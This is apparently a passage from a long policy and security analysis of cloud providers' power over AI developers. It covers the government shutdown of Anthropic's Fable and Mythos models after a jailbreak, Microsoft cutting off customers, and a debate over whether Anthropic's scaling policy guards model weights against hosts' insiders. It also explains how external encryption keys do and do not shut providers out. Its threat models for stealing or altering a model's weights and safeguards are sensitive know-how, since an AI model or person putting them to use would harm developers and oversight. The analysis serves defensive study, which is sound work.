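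The government acted within about a day. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They cited a threat to national security but, according to an Anthropic source, gave no details. Soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. The letter warned of civil and criminal penalties.

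The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. But US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign. It had no way to comply by restricting only some access, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

Administration officials said Mythos was more dangerous than any other model and that the jailbreak exposed its abilities. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The officials also had older grievances. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 due to get Mythos. Officials suspected one of them, a South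 Korean telecommunications company, of having links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a company when the government asked.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and fairly simple, and that other available models could produce the same results. It said almost no new model could be released if the government applied this standard to everyone. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending computer systems normally ask. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the letter stretched export laws that were not designed for publicly available AI services. These are serious objections, but Anthropic gave Moussouris the report and asked her to read it, and outsiders cannot easily judge how dangerous the jailbreak was without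 seeing the report themselves.

Talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, *Politico* reported two days later that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger. Meanwhile, an administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, a requirement another source called a "de-facto licensing regime". The restriction on access has since ended.

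### Amazon's part

Amazon is one of Anthropic's cloud hosts and has invested at least $13 billion in it, so its role in the shutdown surprised many people. The reports differ on how deliberate that role was. Axios says Amazon called officials to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also called. Herrera and Nolan, whose sources include people familiar with Amazon, say that Jassy was already due to speak to the White House about something else, and that he also told Bessent he was worried about every leading developer's models. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

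Nothing in these accounts suggests that Amazon used its control of Anthropic's machines. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers found the weakness by asking Fable questions. Amazon had technical staff who tested the model and a chief executive whom the treasury secretary would listen to. A company that finds a serious flaw has good reason to report it, and Amazon told Anthropic first. But encryption, separate keys and strict limits on Amazon's engineers would not have prevented any of this.

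Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Herrera and Nolan say that Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline, and Axios says only that users lost access to Fable, but neither report says who disabled any copies on the cloud platforms. If the cloud providers did, the case would be direct evidence of hosts withholding a developer's model on a government's instructions. If Anthropic did, it had kept some control over the copies its hosts were serving. In either case, changing hosts would not have helped Anthropic, because Lutnick addressed his letter to the company.

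### When a provider cuts off a customer

Two cases involving Microsoft provide better evidence of what happens when a provider itself withdraws a service.

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies generally may not provide services to people under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

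Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of Khan, the official under sanctions. Both statements can be true, because one person can lose an account while the institution keeps its contract. They do not show whether Microsoft closed the account or the court removed Khan to protect everyone else's accounts. If the court removed him, the sanctions were even more effective, because the customer acted before its provider had to.

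Later that year Microsoft cut off some services to a military customer without a government order. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls. Some Microsoft employees had already been protesting about the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft opened a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had "ceased and disabled" certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company's terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

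Microsoft said it had respected the customer's privacy by reviewing its own business records and not the customer's content. Those records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A provider can therefore learn a good deal about a customer, and decide to stop serving it, without reading its content. The unit had some time to prepare, however, and the *Guardian* reported that it had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the original story.

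People may approve of this decision and object to what happened to Khan, or the reverse, but both cases depended on an American company's ability to switch off an account. Microsoft was also able to enforce a ban on mass surveillance against a military customer because it ran the servers. Anthropic, which does not run the servers for Claude Gov, says it has no technical means of doing the same there.

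### The powers used in each case

The table below sorts the cases by the four powers a provider has over a customer's safeguards: to read, change, impersonate and withhold.

| Case | Kind of pressure | Power demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, 2026 | Order to military contractors, with no basis in statute | None; it threatened withholding by Anthropic's hosts |
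| Designation under section 4713, 2026 | Order to remove Claude from Defense Department work | None by a host; a customer dropped a supplier |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, 2026 | Threatened order to supply Claude without restrictions | None |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Order restricting access | Withhold, by the developer; the hosts' part is unknown |
| The prosecutor's email, 2025 | Sanctions | Withhold, by Microsoft or by the court |
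| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Press reports and employee protests; no order | Withhold, by Microsoft |
| Apple's encrypted backups, 2025 | Reported secret order to provide access | Change, made openly; the government wanted the power to read |

There is strong evidence that governments and providers can stop a service, and in most of these cases they did so within days. There is much less evidence about whether they can alter one. Apple altered its own product and announced the change. Nobody in these cases impersonated a customer's staff, and no public case shows a provider secretly altering an AI developer's safeguards, with or without a government order.

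The absence of public cases of alteration is somewhat reassuring, because engineers would have to make the change and any of them might talk. But users notice a disabled model or a closed account within minutes, whereas a filter that lets through slightly more than it should could go unnoticed for a long time. Public cases would therefore mostly involve stopping a service, even if alteration also happened. Large companies can also keep quiet about arrangements that many of their employees know about. For example, Microsoft used digital escorts on Pentagon systems for nearly a decade before ProPublica reported it.

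## Do AI developers count their cloud provider among possible attackers?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it has used since September 2023 to manage catastrophic risks, is unusually specific about which attackers the company promises to protect its model weights from. In November 2025 a critic argued that these attackers included Anthropic's own cloud providers, and that Anthropic was probably failing to keep its promise.

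### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that became stricter as models became more dangerous. At ASL-3, Anthropic undertook to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal model weights, and it listed which attackers it meant.

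| Anthropic promised protection against | Anthropic made no such promise about |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws |
| Corporate espionage teams | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | "State-compromised" insiders |
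| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it |

The last exclusion was new. Until 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to every sophisticated insider, including those acting for themselves or for another company, a change Anthropic called a minor revision.

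### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) there on the day Microsoft joined Amazon and Google as a host for Claude. He reasoned as follows.

1. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host the weights.
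2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep copies of the weights in many data centres. Habryka inferred this from the number of regions where they offer Claude, and concluded that most of these were ordinary data centres without special precautions.
3. A senior executive at a host could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for instance by having someone alter the entry logs. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had cameras there, or logs it could verify for itself.
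4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably not protected against a group it had promised to resist.

Habryka objected that Anthropic's practice did not match the policy. He did not call the practice reckless, and he wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. Companies might hesitate to spend $100 billion on a model that rivals could steal, and outsiders might use a stolen copy to check whether a secret model was dangerous.

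### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including on cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied in a brief email that the May revision dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record.

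These answers are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere even if that standard doesn't cover the hosts' executives. But a customer who read only the first answer might think that Anthropic had protected Claude from Amazon, while the second implies that Anthropic had not promised to.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, also said Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve a theft given how capable AI was at the time. His main concern about models of that period was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, so he thought stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough. He accepted that a host might become a more serious risk as models improved.

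### Who is an insider?

Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic, perhaps including contractors. He had consulted between five and 15 people, and was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him. He also asked Claude and Google's Gemini, and their answers supported his reading, though a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what Anthropic meant. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which covers people with authorised access to an organisation's resources, including contractors and vendors.

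CISA's definition makes sense for a host because a technician at Amazon, like an engineer at Anthropic, has legitimate access through their job and is therefore hard to guard against. But the policy defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", and many people may have access to a machine without permission to open what is on it. Habryka estimated that this test would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included the hosts' staff, while the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had that. He had asked colleagues why the policy was worded as it was, but he was still not sure.

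If a sophisticated insider is anyone with access to the systems, the exclusion covers the hosts' data-centre managers and probably their executives, and Anthropic promised nothing about them. If the term covers only people with authorised access to the weights, most of these people are not sophisticated insiders, and a team of them looks like an ordinary corporate espionage team. Anthropic would then have kept its promise only if they could not get the weights. Karnofsky guessed that extracting the weights would be quite difficult for someone who could merely log in to the same machines, but said he was not confident of this.

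Excluding a wide group of insiders also weakens the rest of the promise. As another participant pointed out, criminal groups commonly break into a company by taking over an insider's account. If Anthropic cannot withstand its sophisticated insiders, it may not withstand a criminal group that has stolen one of their logins. Counting more of the host's employees as insiders increases the number of logins that such a group could use this way.

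Anthropic might have had a stronger defence in its exclusion of about ten highly capable non-state groups. Habryka rejected this defence in advance, because a host would not need a new kind of attack to steal from its own data centre, and because he thought well over ten organisations were as capable as Amazon and Google. But the exclusion depends on a group's capability, whatever method it uses, and Google could plausibly be among the ten non-state organisations best able to find unknown software flaws. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky made this argument in the discussion.

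The definition of an insider hardly matters if a government is behind the theft, because the policy excluded both insiders compromised by a state and state-sponsored operations aimed at Anthropic. If officials secretly made a host's staff copy Claude's weights, the staff would fall under one exclusion or the other. The ASL-3 security standard was also limited to the theft of weights and didn't address a host's power to change, impersonate or withhold the model.

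### How much of the argument is documented?

The policy's wording is on record, and the hosts almost certainly have the weights. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains and runs Claude in Amazon's data centres and uses Google's AI chips, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their cloud customers. Habryka had less evidence that the data centres lacked special precautions, since a list of regions does not show what is inside the buildings.

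He also inferred that an executive could get a team to the machines. That inference is reasonable because the host employs the guards and keeps the entry logs. But an outsider cannot tell how many employees would have to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or report the plan.

The participants disagreed most about whether a team with physical access to the machine could extract the weights. Habryka relied on conversations with security specialists and on Anthropic's paper about confidential inference, which proposes hardware protections that he said most data centres lacked. One participant responded by citing AWS's Nitro design, which AWS says denies access to its own operators. This person quoted a review in which the security firm NCC Group found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims", and argued that physical access to a server room does not necessarily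 give access to customers' data.

That answer is good if the attacker is a lone technician, but weaker if the attacker is an executive with authority over Nitro's engineers. It also depends on Google's and Microsoft's systems being equally strong. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's were worse, but stressed that he was unsure.

Habryka therefore claims a little more in his title than he proved. The policy did not clearly cover Anthropic's hosts, and Anthropic offered no public evidence that its protections could withstand them, but neither fact proves that a host could have taken the weights. He suggested that Anthropic write an explicit exception for major hosts, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Any of these changes would have given outsiders more information without revealing a security measure.

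### Would a host try it?

Habryka put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft at about 50%, and the chance that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. Both figures are personal guesses with no data behind them. The chance of a successful theft would be lower than 6%, because an attempt could fail.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka that the chance of Microsoft having a team to attack its own American customers was about zero. He said the theft would almost certainly be a felony and the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any gain. Habryka agreed that the theft did not look like a good bet at the time, but pointed out that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests for what he considered a smaller reward.

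He also described a case where theft might look attractive. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and that stealing weights makes Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the theft pays as long as getting caught would cost less than 30% of the company's value. A large company might well survive a loss of that size. But the calculation treats the company as a single decision-maker, even though its shareholders would get most of the gain and its executives would go to prison.

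Amazon and Google have another reason not to steal Claude. They own part of Anthropic and, according to Hindustan Times, collect a fee when their customers buy Claude, so they would lose money if a theft ruined the company. The prospect of losing money would not deter someone who wanted to use the model to take power.

### Where a host falls on RAND's scale

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels (SLs) that developers now use to describe their security. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably stop.

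| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations |

One participant in the LessWrong discussion searched RAND's report for the word "insider". The report gives "company employees" as an example of insider threats at SL3, which suggests there are other kinds, but it mentions only employees almost everywhere else. A host's technician who acts alone fits reasonably at SL3. A host acting on its leaders' orders belongs nearer SL4, since it has the money and expertise of a leading institution, and a government that put its full effort into an operation through the host could reach SL5.

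However, the scale doesn't fit hosts well, because it mostly ranks attackers by skill and resources, while a host's main advantage is its position. Tarn, the invented developer, might build defences that would take a foreign intelligence agency a year to penetrate from outside, and still lose its weights to a small team at its provider working from the infrastructure beneath those defences.

### What replaced the commitment

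Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund (2026) report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It now only recommends SL4, which is meant to stop theft by state-level adversaries, for the industry as a whole. Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones.

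This leaves the position of hosts much as it was. Anthropic still promises ASL-3, and the 2025 dispute never settled whether that includes protection against a host's executives. Anthropic no longer promises to reach by itself the stronger level that might cover a host acting under government orders. Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the passage about insiders. Williams and Freund describe the changes in detail but mention neither a new definition of an insider nor a rule about cloud providers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has no section devoted to hosts.

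Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing threats, protections and its reasons for going ahead with a model. A report could state whether Anthropic treats a host as an attacker and which of the host's powers it has tested its defences against. But Anthropic decides what to redact, and an outside reviewer has to examine the redactions only if they are significant and the model is exceptionally capable.

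Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same. This promise may not help much against cloud providers, because a competitor that owned its data centres could exclude outside technicians entirely, and Anthropic could probably reply that doing the same would cost it far more.

### Google and OpenAI

Google hosts its own models. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, based on RAND's scale, for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Google's data-centre technicians are insiders under any definition, because they work for the same company as the model's developers, so Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's dispute. But if Google's leaders misused a model, there would be no outside host that could refuse to supply the computers.

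OpenAI, like Anthropic, runs on other companies' infrastructure. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework described security largely in terms of controls, such as layered defences and restricted access. A critic would struggle to show from that document, or from OpenAI's 2024 account of its research computers on Azure, that OpenAI had broken a promise about Microsoft. Habryka had a case against Anthropic only because Anthropic had named the attackers it meant to stop. A developer that names none is less exposed to this kind of criticism but tells the public less.

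### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public have to warn investors about serious risks, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is another account of the risks the company sees.

Anthropic's IPO filing shows how hard it would be for the company to leave its cloud providers. Anthropic says moving its work elsewhere would be "costly" and "time-consuming". Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, a total of about $269 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) also lists up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, which develops a rival model, Grok. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of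 its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts all of Anthropic's computing contracts at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic also depends on its cloud providers for sales. Customers who bought Claude through a cloud provider brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its pricing and commercial terms and might favour their own models. An earlier confidential draft said that these relationships could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

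Of the four powers, Anthropic has warned investors about withholding, at least for commercial reasons. Press accounts of its IPO filing do not report a warning that a host could copy Claude's weights or alter its safeguards. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says that Anthropic expects attempts on its models and data from nation-states, state-sponsored groups and company insiders, and gives the example of a spy who gets a job at Anthropic under a false identity. As in 2025, it is unclear whether "insiders" with access to Anthropic's systems include a host's staff.

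Reporters could have missed a narrower warning in a 335-page document. Even if the document has none, Anthropic may still consider theft by a host possible. Lawyers draft risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits, and few would want to describe Amazon as a possible thief in the same document where the company promotes Amazon as a partner.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that its checks on customers' identities vary with how they get access to Claude, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud providers, so a weaker check on one of their platforms could matter a great deal. But the warning is about dishonest customers and assumes that the cloud provider is honest.

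The filing treats governments as a separate danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. A government that took over Anthropic would do so openly and would face the company's lawyers. The warnings Nolan reports do not cover the quieter option of getting a copy of the weights through a cloud provider.

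## Does keeping the encryption keys elsewhere shut the provider out?

A provider that holds only encrypted files and cannot use the key has nothing readable to give a government or an executive who wants a developer's weights. Several cloud services therefore let customers keep their keys outside the provider's systems. This works well for files in storage. But a machine has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model, and on rented infrastructure that machine belongs to the provider.

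### How envelope encryption works

Cloud services usually encrypt a file with one key and then encrypt that key with another. AWS calls this envelope encryption because the encrypted file and its encrypted key are stored together, as if in one envelope. If Tarn, the invented developer, saved its model weights in cloud storage, the service would usually encrypt them this way.

1. The storage service asks the provider's key service for a data key, which will encrypt this one file.
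2. The key service creates the data key and returns two copies, one readable and one encrypted with Tarn's master key.
3. The storage service encrypts the weights with the readable copy and then destroys that copy.
4. It stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights.
5. When someone with permission opens the file, the storage service sends the encrypted data key back. The key service decrypts it with the master key, and the storage service uses the result to decrypt the weights.

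The provider's disks hold the weights encrypted with a data key, and the data key encrypted with a master key. The data key is very short, and a single use of the master key decrypts it. The data key then decrypts the whole file of weights.

Providers normally keep master keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. These devices make a master key very hard to steal, but anyone who can get the device to decrypt the data key for the weights file can read the weights without stealing the master key.

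### The keys to three laptops

A recent American case shows why it matters who holds a key. Brewster, in *Microsoft gave FBI keys to unlock encrypted data, exposing major privacy flaw*, reported in January 2026 that the FBI had served Microsoft with a search warrant in early 2025. Investigators in Guam were looking into the theft of Covid unemployment money and had three laptops they could not read because the disks were encrypted with BitLocker, which many Windows computers turn on automatically.

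Microsoft gave the FBI recovery keys from its servers, where BitLocker stores them by default. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* calls this the first known case of its kind. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft says sure, it'll hand over your encrypted data to the FBI*, the company gets about 20 such requests a year and cannot help if it doesn't hold the key. Its spokesperson said that customers are in the best position to decide how to manage their keys, but many customers probably don't know they have a choice. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said that "if you have access to keys, eventually law enforcement is going to come".

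The FBI already had the laptops in this case and lacked only the keys. A cloud provider that manages its customer's keys also has the encrypted files, so a single warrant to the provider can be enough to obtain both.

### Four places to keep the master key

Tarn has four main choices. The third column of the table shows who would be technically able to obey an order, since no court appears to have ruled on each arrangement.

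| Arrangement | Who can use the master key | Who could obey an order to use it | If the customer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | The provider's services | The provider | The customer has no separate key to withhold |
| Customer-managed key, kept in the provider's key service | Anyone the customer's rules admit, as the provider's software applies them | The provider or the customer | The provider's software stops using the key |
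| External key | Anyone whose request the customer's key system accepts | The customer, or a company that runs the key system for it | The provider cannot decrypt stored data, but data keys already in use keep working |
| Encryption before upload | The customer | The customer | The provider has only unreadable data |

Google's Cloud HSM service keeps customer-managed keys in hardware that prevents anyone, "including Google", from extracting them, according to Google Cloud (2021). But Google owns and administers that hardware, and its software controls which requests the hardware answers. Tarn can write the rule for using its key and can disable the key, which helps against a thief or a careless employee but much less against a provider that is willing to change the rule.

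Encryption before upload is the strongest of the four for files that the provider only has to store. Google offers a version for Workspace, its office software, in which the customer controls the keys and chooses the identity service that admits people to them. The choice of identity service matters because a customer that relied on Google's would still be exposed to a false login. Microsoft's Double Key Encryption protects Office documents and emails with two keys, one in Azure and one that the customer keeps, and a reader needs both. Microsoft's servers can't read these files, so online features that need to read them, such as content search, don't work.

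Tarn could use either product for its notes on how it trained the model. For the weights, it could encrypt a backup on its own computers and upload that. But if Tarn trains the model on rented machines, the weights exist in readable form in the provider's building before Tarn can make an encrypted backup.

### External keys at AWS and Google

With an external key, the provider's services can still work with the data, but they have to send a request to the customer's key system each time they need a data key decrypted.

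In AWS's version, External Key Store, AWS's key service sends a request to a proxy, a program that the customer supplies. The proxy passes the request to the customer's key manager, which uses the key and returns the result through the proxy. The key never leaves the key manager, and the customer can cut AWS off by disconnecting the proxy, which AWS describes as "effectively a kill switch you control".

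AWS also encrypts each data key with a key of its own before sending it out, so the data key has two layers of encryption. AWS's *External key stores* explains that neither side can then decrypt it alone. This protects the data key in transit, but it also means that Tarn cannot open the files outside AWS, even with its own key. AWS can therefore still withhold access to the files. If it closed Tarn's account, the external key would be useless, so Tarn would need another copy of its weights that it had encrypted separately.

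How independent the arrangement is depends on where the customer puts the parts. AWS lets customers run the proxy inside their own private network on AWS, and a customer who does so has put its kill switch on AWS's machines. The key manager has to be outside AWS but can be in any other cloud, including another American hyperscaler's. If Tarn pays a specialist company to run it, a government can serve its order on that company. If Tarn runs it, the government can come to Tarn, as the FBI did to Lavabit, although Tarn would at least know about the demand and could contest it. (Tarn could also split control of the key among several parties in different countries.)

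Google's equivalent is Cloud External Key Manager. Google Cloud says it never stores or caches the external key. It also says that without the customer's permission, it "would only be able to produce ciphertext" (encrypted data) in response to a demand for files encrypted with that key. These claims cover only the products that support the feature.

AWS and Google give the customer different information about a request. AWS identifies the account making the request and the key to be used. The customer's proxy can accept or refuse requests by account, but it has to trust AWS's identity service to identify the account correctly. Google can also give a reason for the request.

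### A request with a reason attached

Google's Key Access Justifications feature attaches a code to every request for the key, and the customer sets a policy listing the codes it will accept. Suppose Tarn keeps its weights in Google Cloud under an external key, and a prosecutor serves Google with a warrant for the weights.

1. Google's lawyers accept the warrant as valid, and an employee starts to retrieve the file.
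2. The storage service has the encrypted weights but needs the data key. It asks for decryption.
3. Google's systems send the encrypted data key to Tarn's key manager with the code THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* defines this as access in response to a legal request or legal process.
4. The key manager compares the code with Tarn's policy. Tarn has left legal demands off the list, so the key manager refuses.
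5. Google can give the prosecutor the encrypted file, but not the weights. The prosecutor has to go to Tarn for the key or give up.

Tarn can refuse only in its own key manager. Google also records the reason in its audit logs, but Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* says Google writes the entry only after the operation is complete, when it is too late to refuse.

The consequences of refusing vary with the code.

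| Reason code | Meaning | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | The customer's own account is using the data | The service becomes unavailable |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Google's automated systems are indexing, caching or backing up data | The service becomes unavailable |
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | Staff are working on the customer's ticket | Staff cannot resolve some tickets |
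| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Staff are debugging or repairing the service | The service is less reliable and harder to recover after an outage |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google is investigating security, fraud, abuse or compliance | Google cannot decrypt the stored data for its review |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google is responding to a legal demand | Google can supply only encrypted data |

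The last two rows are a real advance on Customer Lockbox, which lets the customer refuse neither.

The feature is available only through Assured Workloads, Google's service for customers with special regulatory needs, and some versions of that service only log the reasons and don't let the customer refuse. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, the feature covers only the moment when data pass from storage into use. Google names only two makers of external key managers that support it, Fortanix and Thales. A customer also has to write its own policy, because the default described in an older version of Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* accepts every client and every supported reason.

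### Who vouches for the reason?

Google supplies the code that gives the reason for each key request. Tarn's key manager receives the code but can't see what the employee inside Google is doing. In *Key Access Justifications*, the announcement of the feature, Valente (2019) promised customers that Google would commit "to protect the integrity of our controls and the justifications". Google doesn't appear to have published an outside audit of whether the codes are true.

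A gag order could conflict with this commitment, because sending the legal-demand code to Tarn's key manager would reveal the demand to Tarn, and Google's definition of the code makes no exception for secret demands. Google could obey the order without misstating its reason by handing over the encrypted file and not requesting the key. If it requested the key under a different code, Tarn's policy would allow the request.

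The first two codes in the table would be the most useful to a dishonest provider, because Tarn cannot refuse them and stay in business. Google's automated systems produce them constantly, so one extra request among thousands would be hard to notice. Sending a false code would require somebody to tamper with the software that assigns reasons, but impersonating Tarn's staff would not. If someone logs in as Tarn's engineer and opens the weights, the accurate code is CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS, since Tarn's own account is using the data.

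Google partly guards against impersonation. If a Google administrator has reset the customer's most powerful account in the past seven days, or an emergency operation by Google has involved the same project, the code changes to MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS. Tarn can refuse requests with that code while it investigates. But the warning lapses after a week unless something else triggers it, and it might not detect a forged login token, like those intruders made with Microsoft's signing key in 2023, because a forger doesn't need to reset an account.

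Other codes are vague. REASON_UNSPECIFIED means no reason is available, perhaps because of a bug. CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING means a technical fault stopped Google from giving a more precise reason, and it can cover anything from Tarn's own access to Google's staff working on reliability. Google Cloud recommends that customers accept the second code, because refusing it could cause an outage. That is sensible advice for an ordinary business, but a developer that distrusts its provider would be agreeing in advance to some requests without knowing their purpose.

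### The model in memory

Even if the reasons given for key requests are always honest, the customer's control ends once it approves a request, and Tarn has to approve one every time it starts its model. The machine then gets the data key, decrypts the weights as it reads them from disk, and loads them into memory. From that point, the external key no longer protects the weights from the provider.

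When AWS's key service sends the data key to a server, it encrypts the key so that only that server's Nitro card can read it. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* says that the card keeps the readable key only in temporary memory, and only while the disk is attached. These measures would thwart a thief on the network or an employee on another server. However, AWS designs the card, and AWS's management software specifies which card the key service encrypts for.

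Refusal also works more slowly than the term "kill switch" suggests. According to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, when a customer disables the master key for a disk in use, new requests for the key fail almost immediately. The running machine carries on, however, because it already has the data key. The refusal affects that disk only when someone detaches it and tries to reattach it. AWS's S3 storage can also keep using a cached data key for a few minutes.

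Suppose Tarn learns that officials have ordered its provider to take over the model, and immediately disconnects its key manager. The provider can no longer decrypt the backups or any stored copy that isn't in use, but the running model keeps answering questions. Tarn can try to shut down the machines, but its commands go through the provider's control plane, and the provider could ignore them and leave the machines running for as long as it liked. If the provider can read the machines' memory, it can also copy the weights to a new disk under its own key, and withholding Tarn's keys would have no effect on that copy.

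An external key helps Tarn most before a dispute starts, and for models Tarn isn't running. Tarn can keep an old model, or a finished one awaiting release, in the provider's storage with little risk that the provider will read it. But a model that serves customers all day is in readable form on many machines at once. An external key also doesn't stop the provider from routing traffic around Tarn's output filter.

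Closing the gap in memory requires hardware that keeps memory encrypted while the model runs and can prove it to Tarn's key manager. Key managers have started to support this. Thales, for example, lets a customer restrict which of Google's encrypted-memory machines may use a key.

### When the key server fails

Keeping its key outside AWS would let Tarn refuse requests, but Tarn could also fail to answer them by accident. It would have to keep its proxy and key manager running day and night, with enough capacity for every request AWS sends. One of the product's managers described this on AWS's blog as "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". According to AWS, if either goes down or takes longer than about 250 milliseconds to respond, the failure spreads to everything that depends on the key. Tarn could not start a virtual machine or retrieve a file from storage.

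Losing the key is worse than an outage, because nobody can recover the data. If a developer's only copy of its weights is encrypted under an external key, a fault in the much cheaper device that holds the key could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

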